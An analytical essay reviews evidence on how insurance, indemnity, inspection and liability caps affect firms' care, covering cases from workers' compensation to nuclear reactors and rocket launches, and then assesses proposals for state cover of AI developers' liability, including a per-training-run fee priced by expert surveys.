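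Research on experience rating mostly suggests that it makes workplaces safer, but doesn't establish by how much. In 1991 John Ruser found that more generous benefits raised reported injuries less at large manufacturing plants, whose premiums follow their own records most closely, than at small ones. Large plants differ from small ones in many other ways, so experience rating may not explain the difference. In 2007 Tompa and colleagues reviewed the literature and found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries.

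An employer can also lower its premium without preventing injuries, by contesting claims, hurrying injured workers back on light duties, or discouraging them from claiming at all. Thomason and Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and reported in 2002 that experience rating led them both to improve safety and to manage claims more aggressively. In 2009 GAO surveyed occupational health practitioners in the United States, and more than a third said they had come under pressure to give workers insufficient treatment to hide or play down an injury. GAO listed fear of higher compensation costs among employers' reasons for under-reporting injuries.

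A firm can hardly conceal a death at work, so this problem affects Viscusi and Moore's result less than it affects studies of minor injuries. AI incidents are very easy to conceal, because the developer may be the only party that knows its model caused the harm. A government that used experience rating for AI would need another source of information about incidents, or a penalty for concealment as severe as the one for tank owners.

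### Inspections with and without penalties

The evidence on inspections is unusually good because California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections by lottery among firms in dangerous industries. This makes it hard to explain the results by the kind of firm that attracts inspectors. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of the chosen firms with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. They reported in *Science* in 2012 that injury claims fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs.

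Inspections may achieve much less when they don't lead to a penalty. Haviland and colleagues found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories fell by about a fifth in the two years after government inspections that led to a penalty, but found no such fall after inspections that did not. Inspectors impose penalties where they find hazards, so the two groups of factories were not identical to begin with. Even so, an insurer or a state fund that inspects firms should probably attach some consequence to what it finds, such as a higher premium.

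### Hospitals that certify themselves

England has the closest thing to a state indemnity that charges for risk. NHS Resolution, a public body, pays negligence claims against NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, and each trust pays it a yearly contribution. Assessors used to check trusts against written risk-management standards, and trusts received a discount of 10%, 20% or 30% depending on the level they reached. These assessments ended in about 2014. Better-run hospitals were more likely to pass, so a good safety record among the trusts with the largest discounts would not have shown that the discounts improved safety.

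Since 2018 a different incentive has applied to maternity care, which accounted for £2.5 billion of the £4.9 billion cost of clinical negligence in 2024/25. Each trust pays an extra 10% on top of its maternity contribution and gets the money back if it carries out ten safety actions, such as reviewing every baby's death with a standard method. HFMA's *Maternity safety* quotes an official as saying the actions resemble the old maternity standards, except that trusts now certify their own compliance. In the first year, 75 of 132 trusts reported meeting all ten.

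A trust gets the refund only if it completes all ten actions. Suppose its maternity contribution is £10 million, so it has £1 million at stake. If it has completed eight actions and can manage only one more, the refund gives it no reason to do so, although it can apply for a smaller grant to help it improve. If it has completed nine and most of the tenth, it has a £1 million incentive to declare the tenth complete.

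Many trusts wrongly certified their own compliance. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust's *Maternity Incentive Scheme Statement* (2020) says that the trust lacked the evidence to support its claims of full compliance in the first two years and would repay the money it had received. The Independent reports that the payment arrived during an inspection by the national care regulator, which later rated the trust's maternity services inadequate. The BBC's *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care*, a report about hospitals in Leeds, adds that 24 trusts, nearly a fifth of the total, had to repay money from the first four years of the scheme, and that 18 of them had to do so more than once. For most of these trusts, the first repayment did not prevent or reveal every other mistake.

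The errors behind these repayments may have been honest, since a standard can be ambiguous and a board may believe what its staff tell it. But an inspector who visited the wards would have caught many of them before the money was paid.

NHS Resolution has since begun to check three of the ten actions against outside data and to re-examine past declarations. Fewer re-examinations now end in a downgrade. *A year in the Maternity Incentive Scheme 2024/25* (NHS Resolution, 2025) reports that outside checks led to no downgrades in the sixth year.

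NHS Resolution's 2026 evaluation found that the share of trusts meeting all ten actions rose from 53% in the first year to 84% in the sixth. Part of the rise may be due to an easier test, since the scheme cut the detailed requirements from 155 to 84 between the fifth and sixth years. The evaluation found no statistically significant link between compliance and rates of stillbirth or newborn death. This is weak evidence either way, because most trusts now comply and few are left to compare them with. Deaths fell nationally over the period, but several other safety programmes were running at the same time.

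Clark's *NHS Resolution Maternity Incentive Scheme report* summarises an independent evaluation by Cambridge researchers, who interviewed 35 people involved in the scheme. Most agreed that the money makes hospital boards pay attention, and some maternity staff had used it as a "fantastic lever" to obtain posts and equipment. Others complained that proving compliance had become an "industry" that took time away from patients. The researchers also looked for a fall in claims for a nerve injury that can happen during birth, but it was too early to tell because families may take years to claim.

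A company would probably respond to a refund more strongly than a hospital does, for better and worse. Its owners could keep the money, whereas an NHS trust has to spend it on care. If developers could lower their fees just by stating that they had run certain tests, an AI scheme would therefore invite at least as many false statements as the NHS scheme has had.

### Compulsory bonds for Texas oil producers

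When a small oil company goes bankrupt, it may leave unplugged wells that leak into groundwater, and the public pays to seal them. Texas let most producers operate without setting aside money for this until late 2001, when it began requiring each of them to buy a bond. If a producer abandons a well, the bond company pays the state and can then pursue the producer for the money. The bond company therefore wants to know whether a producer is sound before issuing a bond, and it charges riskier firms more or demands collateral.

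Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licence, and renewal dates fell more or less at random through the year, so he could compare firms that needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one. The requirement immediately pushed about 5% of producers out of the market, mainly small firms, which tended to have poor environmental records. Among producers that stayed, the smaller ones cut output by about 4%, while the largest fifth did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes, including some related to water pollution, improved sharply.

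The Texas record is good evidence that requiring cover can raise safety where firms could otherwise avoid paying for the harm they cause. Much of the gain came from risky firms leaving, so it is weaker evidence of how much the remaining firms changed their methods. A government that wants a sandbox full of start-ups may not welcome such departures. The record suggests only that the firms priced out by a requirement would be riskier than average, not that each of them would be dangerous.

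### State deposit insurance before 1933

Eight American states insured bank deposits between 1908 and 1930, before the federal government did. Each state's banks paid into a common fund according to the size of their deposits, with little regard to the risks they took, and all eight funds failed.

Yin and colleagues mention an earlier study of Kansas, where insured banks failed more often than uninsured ones. The researchers could not tell whether banks had grown careless once someone else bore the loss or whether risky banks had been keener to join. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) had a better comparison because national banks in the same towns could not take part. During the First World War, when farm prices were high, insured banks drew deposits away from uninsured banks nearby. Insured banks no longer had to reassure depositors that they were sound, as uninsured banks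 did. When farm prices collapsed after the war, the insured systems suffered especially heavy losses.

State supervisors also oversaw the insured banks, but they did not make up for the scrutiny that depositors had stopped providing. Free cover for hospitals that buy AI tools could likewise lead them to scrutinize developers less. But banking differs from most accident risks because a bank that gambles may earn a great deal if the gamble succeeds, while a tank owner who neglects corrosion saves only the cost of a new tank. An AI developer rushing to release a model is arguably more like the bank.

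### Which terms keep firms careful

Risk-based premiums have the best support of any pricing term, and they worked best where the insurer could observe precautions directly. Fuel tanks suited this approach because engineers understood why they leaked, their designs were similar, and Michigan alone recorded well over a thousand leaks a year in the early 1990s. Nobody has comparable data on AI, so an insurer that checked a developer's precautions would still be guessing how much each one reduced risk.

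Making insured firms bear part of each loss is among economists' most common recommendations, though few studies isolate its effect. The private policies in Michigan had deductibles of at least $5,000, but these came in alongside other changes, so their effect cannot be separated. Fenn, Gray and Rickman reported in 2007 that English hospitals which bore more of the cost of claims used some diagnostic scans more often. The study of military doctors showed that more scans do not necessarily make care safer. Experience rating offers indirect support for the recommendation, because a firm whose premium rises after an accident in effect pays part of the loss in instalments.

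Nearly every proposal for state cover excludes gross misconduct, but nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar schemes with and without this exclusion. It may have little effect, as with the PREP Act's exception for wilful misconduct. The private insurance policies for storage tanks went much further and excluded losses from any breach of environmental law. A broader exclusion like this puts more pressure on the firm but can leave the victim without compensation.

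The power to withdraw cover is equally popular, and it is equally untested in state schemes. Governments are reluctant to use it. An official at the federal environmental agency told Yin and colleagues that where a state fund could limit what it paid owners who had broken the rules, that power was "not necessarily exercised". Owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the pollution in the ground. A government that had invited AI companies into a sandbox would face much the same pressure to pay after an accident. Refusing to renew a careless firm's cover before an accident would be easier, because no victim would be waiting for money.

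| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premium | Leaks fell further in Michigan than in states with flat fees; experience rating appears to reduce injuries at work, but firms also contest and hide claims | Moderate |
| Retained share | English hospitals that bore more of the cost of claims ordered more scans; the effect on accidents is unclear | Weak, though widely recommended |
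| Inspection | Injuries fell by 9.4% at randomly inspected workplaces in California; many English hospitals that certified themselves got it wrong | Strong for outside inspectors who can impose penalties; weak for self-certification |
| Compulsory cover | Texas bonds drove out small producers with poor records, and environmental outcomes improved | Moderate to strong where firms could otherwise escape through bankruptcy |
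| Exclusion for gross misconduct | Common in policies and proposals, but no study isolates its effect | Untested, though widely recommended |
| Power to withdraw cover | Private insurers refused some old tanks; state funds seldom used the power | Untested in state schemes, though widely recommended |

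## State cover for nuclear accidents, rocket launches and terrorism

The studies of fuel tanks and workplaces drew on thousands of leaks and injuries, but the disasters that governments promise to cover are too rare to study that way. The United States has had one serious accident at a large commercial nuclear plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the federal schemes for rocket launches and terrorist attacks each went more than 20 years without paying anything. Researchers can learn from the history of nuclear, launch and terrorism cover how the terms work and how firms respond, but they can rarely tell how many accidents there would have been without it.

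If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, a country with 95 reactors would have a 75% chance of going 30 years without one. If state cover made operators careless enough to double that risk, the chance would still be 57%, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that cover does no harm. It is also unclear what "no cover" would mean in practice, because a firm with no formal promise may still expect a bailout, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* calls charity hazard.

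### Who pays after a reactor accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee the public compensation after a nuclear accident and to remove a barrier to private investment in reactors (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). At first, operators bought $60 million of insurance and the government promised another $500 million (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008, *Compensating Nuclear Damage*). In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with industry money, and by 1982 the industry was funding all of the compensation.

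Today the first layer is private insurance. The owner of a large plant must buy $500 million of liability cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool of insurers that sells it. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors.

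If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, wherever the accident happened. Each owes up to $158 million per reactor, and a surcharge can raise this to about $166 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total from insurance and the owners' pool at $16.3 billion, with 95 reactors in the scheme. Owners pay into the pool only after such an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

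If a nuclear accident did $3 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the remaining $2.5 billion, or about $26 million per reactor, over two years.

The industry's liability stops at $16.3 billion. Beyond that, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't name a source of money. The remaining cost could fall on taxpayers, on the industry through a new tax, or on victims if Congress did too little. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $90 billion.

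In return for the cap, owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The arrangement for reactors below 100 megawatts is closer to a true state indemnity. These reactors are outside the pool, and their owners need only $4.5 million to $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and the local population. The federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

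### Do owners police one another?

An accident at one plant could cost every other owner up to $166 million per reactor. Faure and Vanden Borre see this as a strong incentive for owners to monitor one another, partly because operators know far more about one another's plants than an outside insurer does. Owners also have reason to watch one another's finances, since the NRC can collect a bankrupt owner's share from the rest, up to their limits. Because owners divide the loss after an accident, nobody has to set a price in advance for a risk that can't be estimated.

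*Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that pooling gives operators no reason to consider the risks specific to their own plants or locations. The arithmetic largely supports this. Once damages pass $500 million, an owner pays one ninety-fifth of each further dollar, or about a cent, for each reactor it owns, whether or not that reactor failed. But a company with 19 reactors would pay 20 cents.

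Suppose a $2 million repair at a company's only reactor would prevent $10 million of expected damage in the pooled layer. The company's share of that saving is about $105,000, so liability for damages gives it no reason to make the repair. The industry as a whole would save the full $10 million, so the other owners would want the repair done. Mutual monitoring can therefore work only if they have some way to make a careless owner act.

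After Three Mile Island, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Trout notes that the plant owners' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to join. In one case he recounts, a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. In a presentation on why INPO works, James Ellis, a former head of the institute, listed numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account.

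The pooled premium probably had little to do with INPO's creation, though. Congress created the pool in 1975, but the industry did not form INPO until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. The accident did not trigger even that payment, because claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, within the $140 million the insurers had available.

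Owners were much more afraid that another accident would close every plant in the country. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes his remark from a history of INPO. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same explanation for the industry's support of INPO. Taylor and Wolak add that the threat of closure is credible because there are other ways to generate electricity. Banks have less reason to police one another, since no government can do without a financial system.

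New companies may not share the older owners' fear. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later or that INPO's methods needed adapting to smaller reactors. If their reactors stay below 100 megawatts, they will have no share in the pool either.

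### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

The liability cap is a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to insure against damage above it. In principle, its yearly value per reactor is the yearly chance of an accident multiplied by the uncovered damage. If a $100 billion accident had a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, with $84 billion of the damage above the cap, the subsidy would be worth $840,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $8.4 million. There have been too few accidents to tell which figure is closer.

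The economist Anthony Heyes reviewed estimates of the subsidy to nuclear reactors in Regulation (2002), the Cato Institute's magazine. He knew of only two. Dubin and Rothwell had put the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and a co-author then found that Dubin and Rothwell had misinterpreted the insurance arrangements, and correcting the mistake cut the figure to about a tenth.

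Heyes admitted that he knew "squat about nuclear power" and said he did not think his figure was closer to the truth than the one he had corrected. Both studies extrapolated from the premiums that owners paid for the insured layer to the uninsured layer. That method works only if someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe, and Heyes was sure that no one did.

He then guessed that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but most of that range looks far too high. A large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 30 cents, the subsidy to the 103 reactors then covered would have been about $250 billion a year, which implies more than two $100 billion accidents annually. Even 2 cents implies one every six years. His corrected estimate of about $3 million per reactor is roughly 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour.

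Heyes had little doubt that the cap made operators less careful, but he found almost no hard evidence of how much. His best evidence came from a Canadian court case in the 1990s, in which Toronto and other plaintiffs challenged a similar cap. The economist Ralph Winter testified that, according to an internal memo, the nuclear operator Ontario Hydro used its discretion over safety and looked for alternatives to spending more on it, even though it was regulated. Winter concluded that the cap made an accident more likely, but could not say whether by 13% or 35%.

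Trout argues that a liability cap well above what a firm could pay should make the firm only slightly less careful, because bankruptcy already limits its losses. This argument does not fit Price-Anderson very well. The $16.3 billion cap is for the whole industry, and an individual owner pays at most $166 million per reactor for damage to the public, plus any rise in its premium. A large utility could pay much more, unless it keeps the plant in a subsidiary with few assets.

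Still, removing the cap might achieve less than the cap's critics expect. Faure and Vanden Borre list Japan among the countries that set no limit on operators' liability. Tokyo Electric Power estimated in 2008 that a tsunami at Fukushima could exceed 15 metres, but it had not raised its defences when one struck in 2011. The company could not pay for all the damage, and the government had to intervene.

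### What else keeps reactors safe

Compensating the public is only part of what an accident can cost a reactor's owner. Cleaning up the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers spent on the public's claims, and the owner never ran that reactor again. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for on-site damage at each plant.

Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Insurance premiums put much less financial pressure on owners. Faure and Vanden Borre report that American Nuclear Insurers scored each reactor in 12 areas and adjusted its liability premium from 20% below the standard rate to 30% above. On a standard premium of $1.1 million, the best and worst plants' premiums would differ by only $550,000 a year. Gudgel (2023),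 in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, finds a relationship between premiums and measures of nuclear safety, but this doesn't show that premiums change owners' behaviour, because safer plants would get lower premiums anyway.

Electricity deregulation provided a better test of owners' incentives. Many reactors passed from utilities that could recover their costs from customers to companies that earned money only when the reactors ran. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety at these plants did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures. Both kinds of owner faced the same liability rules, so the liability cap cannot explain the difference. However, her measures covered events such as unplanned shutdowns, and a company trying to avoid those might still neglect a precaution against a once-in-a-century flood.

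The cap was also in force before and after Three Mile Island, so it cannot explain the improvement since. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and 91% in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak, and the country has had no comparable accident since 1979. Government inspection and INPO are the more likely causes. Their effects are hard to separate because the NRC tightened its supervision at about the time INPO began work. Still, owners might have run their reactors even more safely with unlimited liability.

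That question may soon become easier to study. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the government's, and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. This argument is reasonable for long-standing INPO members, but it does not justify fewer inspections of start-ups that have not joined.

### Contractors with a free indemnity

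Companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and nuclear weapons plants. Under Price-Anderson, if a contractor's work causes a nuclear accident in the United States, the department pays the damages from the first dollar up to $16.6 billion. Unlike reactor owners, these contractors buy no nuclear liability insurance and pay no fee. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) confirms that the cover applies even to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. This arrangement is probably the closest real case to the free indemnity in the accident model.

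In 1988 Congress made this indemnity compulsory for all such contracts and let the Department of Energy fine indemnified contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules, originally by up to $100,000 per violation per day. Fines on a non-profit contractor cannot exceed its fee for the year, which matters because universities help run some of the laboratories. Employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal charges. The department can also cut a contractor's fee, refuse to renew its contract or bar it from government work, as the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) points out.

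A contractor can be fined before an accident happens. The department usually reimburses a site's running costs, so a contractor is more likely to neglect safety to meet a deadline than to save its own money. Suppose a contractor would lose a $500,000 bonus by stopping to repair a ventilation system, and the repair would cut the chance of a $400 million release by half a percentage point. The repair is worth $2 million to the public, but it saves an indemnified contractor nothing in damages. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the fault, a fine of more than $1 million makes the repair worthwhile for the contractor.

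The department goes further and claims that the indemnity itself "enhances, rather than detracts from" contractors' motivation to work safely. It argues, plausibly, that without cover the most capable companies might refuse the work and leave it to firms with less skill and little to lose. Its other reason is that every indemnified contractor must also obey the safety rules and face the fines. But Congress could impose those rules and fines without indemnifying contractors, so this doesn't show that the indemnity itself improves their motivation.

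The contractors' group, whose members include Bechtel, Fluor and Westinghouse, says there is no evidence that the cover has made anyone less careful. Such evidence would be hard to find, because every contractor doing this work has the same cover. The history gives some reason for concern. Rockwell, which ran the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes there and paid $18.5 million. Neighbours' separate claims over plutonium contamination, against Rockwell and an earlier operator, ended in a $375 million settlement at the government's expense. Most of this conduct came before the fines introduced in 1988, so it is better evidence about an indemnity without penalties than about the present system.

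Accidents have continued, though on a smaller scale. In 2019 a subcontractor at the University of Washington broke open a sealed radioactive source. More than 200 researchers and staff had to move out, and the incident cost about $150 million.

The department and its contractors also argue that the indemnity is cheap. The contractors' group compares $453 million in two large settlements with the $840 million to $3.36 billion that insurance premiums might have cost over the 28 years between the settlements. This is a good argument for the government to insure itself, at least until a much larger accident happens, but it doesn't show whether contractors are careful. A private insurer might also have inspected the sites, but American Nuclear Insurers has routinely declined to cover them, citing their record of contamination and lawsuits.

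In 1988 and 2005, Congress considered and rejected proposals to make contractors liable for gross negligence and willful misconduct. Contractors say that excluding such conduct from state cover would leave them effectively uninsured, because the two terms are too imprecise to rely on, and that they would have to give up the work. A government that depends on a few specialised firms may find it hard to test whether they would really do so.

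### Rocket launches

A commercial launch company gets a state backstop only after it has bought the amount of insurance that a regulator requires. Congress created the scheme in 1988. According to *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025), the Transportation Department and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have noted that private insurers have limited capacity for very large launch claims, which is one reason for the scheme. Another is that a 1972 treaty already makes the United States liable to other countries for damage its launches do on the ground.

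The FAA calculates a launch's maximum probable loss. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The company must insure up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower. The government promises to pay for damage above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (more than $3 billion today), if Congress votes the money. The company is liable for any damage beyond that. The promise does not cover a company's wilful misconduct.

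If the FAA requires $150 million of insurance and a rocket does $400 million of damage, the insurer pays $150 million and the Treasury pays $250 million. The company pays nothing for the Treasury's cover, either before or after the accident. It does pay for the insurance, and it needs more if the rocket has a poor record or flies near a city. This gives the company some reason to choose a safer route, although the incentive stops once the insurance requirement reaches $500 million.

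Safety depends more on the launch licence. The FAA normally licenses a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is below 1 in 10,000. To apply this limit, it needs much of the same information as it does to calculate insurance, including how likely the rocket is to fail and who lives beneath its path. In 2017 GAO warned that weaknesses in the insurance calculation might leave the government with too much of the risk. If the FAA sets the required insurance too low, the company saves on premiums and taxpayers unknowingly take on risk that its insurance should cover.

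Companies also lose heavily when a launch fails, even if no outsider is hurt. In April 2023 SpaceX's first full Starship test wrecked its launch pad and scattered debris, and the rocket broke up in flight. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, and Starship did not fly again until November. For a company trying to develop a rocket quickly, a seven-month delay may well matter more than a higher insurance premium.

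### Anti-terrorism products and terrorism insurance

After the September 2001 attacks, makers of scanners and other security products feared that a single missed bomb could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects them without committing public money. A seller sends its design, test results and insurance details to the Department of Homeland Security, which decides whether the product works and whether the seller would keep it off the market without protection.

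The department approves products at two levels. The seller of a "designated" product is liable only up to the amount of insurance the department requires, and owes no punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product as safe and effective, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence, which a victim can defeat only by showing that the seller deceived the department. Suppose a scanner misses a bomb, the victims' claims against its maker come to $400 million and the required insurance is $50 million. Victims can recover at most $50 million from the maker if the scanner was only designated, and normally nothing if it was also certified, and the Treasury doesn't pay the difference.

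The protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security declares the event an act of terrorism. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had an approved service. The secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled for up to $800 million, so no court decided whether the Act protected it.

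Once a product has approval, the threat of damages gives its seller little reason to improve it, so most of the pressure to do so has to come from the department's review. Approvals last five to eight years, but can lapse if the seller changes the product in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness. The department also offers temporary approval for products still in testing. It normally lasts up to 36 months, restricts where the seller can use the product, and lets the department withdraw protection at any time. Temporary approval is the closest American law comes to a sandbox with a liability cap. Nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of approved and unapproved products, which would be difficult with so few attacks.

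Terrorism reinsurance protects insurers, and through them the owners of buildings that terrorists might attack. Insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies after 2001, so Congress required them to offer terrorism coverage to businesses and agreed to share the losses. When an attack's insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, plus 20% of any losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in losses would pay $360 million, and the Treasury $640 million. The Treasury charges nothing in advance and recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders generally, whether or not they protected their buildings. Because insurers bear part of the losses, they still have a reason to charge less to cover well-guarded buildings. But one owner's precautions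 may only divert an attack to another building, so even a careful study of this scheme would be a poor guide to industrial accidents.

### What each scheme demands

| Scheme | Before cover starts | What the firm itself pays in damages | What else it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactors | A licence and $500 million of insurance per site | Up to about $166 million per reactor, the same as every other owner | The reactor, the clean-up costs and its licence |
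| Energy Department contractors | A contract that binds the firm to the department's safety rules | Nothing, up to the $16.6 billion limit | Fines, fees and future contracts |
| Rocket launches | A licence and insurance up to the maximum probable loss | Nothing until the state's layer runs out | The rocket, its customers and months of flights |
| SAFETY Act products | A government review of the product, and insurance | Nothing beyond its insurance | Its approval and its customers |
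| Terrorism reinsurance | An offer of terrorism cover to business customers | An insurer pays 20% of its premiums, then 20% of further losses | Little |

In the schemes that cover industrial accidents, the government examines the firm or its product before cover starts. Launch companies and large reactor owners must also satisfy an insurer, and insurers have been checking reactors for almost 70 years. The Energy Department, by contrast, has no insurer to help it judge its contractors, so it relies on its own inspectors, who work for the same department that sets the contractors' deadlines.

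After an accident, the firm pays less in damages than the size of the sums might suggest. Reactor owners and launch companies still have a strong reason to prevent accidents, because a disaster usually destroys their own expensive equipment. Scanner makers and AI developers would still have their product after it failed, so much of their incentive to prevent failures would have to come from fines for unsafe conduct and the threat of losing approval.

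## Proposals for state cover of AI harms

Three of the five main proposals for sharing the cost of AI accidents would put public money at risk. Tran would have the state compensate people hurt by sandbox tests, and Trout would make developers buy an indemnity from the government. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layer of federal cover above private insurance. The other two proposals would cost the treasury nothing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes shielding certified developers from lawsuits over what users do with their models. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Friedman proposes making the companies that build the most advanced models pay one another's unpaid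 damages.

| Proposal | Who gets cover | Who pays | What the firm must do | What the firm still loses after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran | Sandbox firms, including after they leave | The public | Follow the sandbox's rules | Undecided |
| Trout | Developers of very large models | The government; developers' fees would fund safety research and other public AI programmes | Pay a fee per training run and answer a regular survey | No damages for covered disasters, though later fees may rise |
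| Ball | Certified developers | The user who misused the model, or nobody | Pass a yearly private audit | Nothing for users' misuse, unless it was grossly negligent; full damages for its own accidents |
| Friedman | Victims of a developer that cannot pay | The other leading developers | Pay a share when a rival fails | Everything it owns, in the strictest version |
| CSIS | Developers, their customers and insurers | Insurers, then an industry pool, then the government | Carry the first layer | Its part of the first two layers |

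### A public fund for sandbox victims

Tran argues that a state running a sandbox shares responsibility for the harm done there, because its officials choose which rules to relax, set the benchmarks, supervise the tests and promote the sandbox as good for the public. This is a good reason for the state to make sure that victims get paid, but not necessarily for it to bear the final cost. The state could pay the woman in the triage case promptly and then recover the money from the developer.

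Tran argues that deterrence can survive without full damages, suggesting that firms may assess risks more carefully if they know that harm could trigger a payment from the fund. It is hard to see why they would if the public pays. Tran also says the proposal would free small firms from "overly defensive" legal and technical design. Some of that design is surely wasteful, but fear of damages might also persuade the triage developer to spend €60,000 on retesting its tool, and a fund that costs the developer nothing would remove that fear.

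The argument about openness is stronger. Firms might admit to incidents more readily, and regulators could use the fund's records to see which kinds of system repeatedly harm people. The discovery of shoulder injuries through the vaccine programme is a small precedent. But an AI fund would need to publish its claims by product, which the vaccine programme does not do.

A claimant would still have to show that an AI system caused her injury. The vaccine programme makes this easier with its table of recognised injuries and time limits, which suits injuries that are easy to recognise, such as a severe allergic reaction an hour after a shot. Nobody could yet write such a table for AI, because the harm can be hard to recognise. A wrong triage ranking, for example, looks like an ordinary long wait. A fund would struggle even more to compensate the diffuse harms that Tran uses to show that firms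 alone cannot pay, such as disinformation and the loss of privacy, because these often have no identifiable victim with a measurable loss.

Tran leaves the fund's design open, arguing that countries' legal traditions and welfare systems differ too much for one design to suit them all. The fund's effect on how careful firms are is therefore still unknown. Tran also concedes that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI innovation. Congress created the vaccine programme after manufacturers had left the market, and Tran would rather act before anything similar happens in AI. Acting early is prudent if the fund keeps firms careful, but otherwise it would be costly.

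### A fee for every training run

Trout's proposal addresses disasters too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. Any developer training a model above a set amount of "effective compute" would have to join a government scheme. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover its liability.

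A government agency would estimate the cost of each disaster scenario, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. If the experts gave a model of a certain size a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the fee for that scenario would be $100 million.

Nobody can check such a probability within a useful time, so the government cannot pay experts for being right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004, to pay them for being honest. In a simplified version it works like this:

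1. Each expert says whether the chance of the disaster is above or below 0.1%.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The organisers score each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share.
4. Experts whose answer proved more common than people had predicted earn more.

Suppose 40% of the experts answer "above", but the typical prediction was 25%. "Above" then scores log(40/25), or 0.47. The other 60% answer "below", compared with a typical prediction of 75%, so "below" scores log(60/75), or −0.22. Prelec's full method also rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

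Experts do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to share that view than a sceptic would. She therefore expects her real opinion to be more common than the average prediction suggests. This works only if she believes enough of the others are answering honestly.

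Developers have an obvious reason to understate their estimates. In a survey that averaged 200 people's estimates, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.1% would cut its own fee by $500,000 per run. The government could pay more than that for honesty, or ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee, so that a lie would help only its rivals. Even then, if five developers agreed to answer zero, each would save about $2 million. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. Developers would also have to avoid polling the experts beforehand, because no answer is surprising once everyone knows the answers.

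Experts on the panel can answer sincerely and still be wrong, and if they share a blind spot, the method pays them for answers that reflect it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

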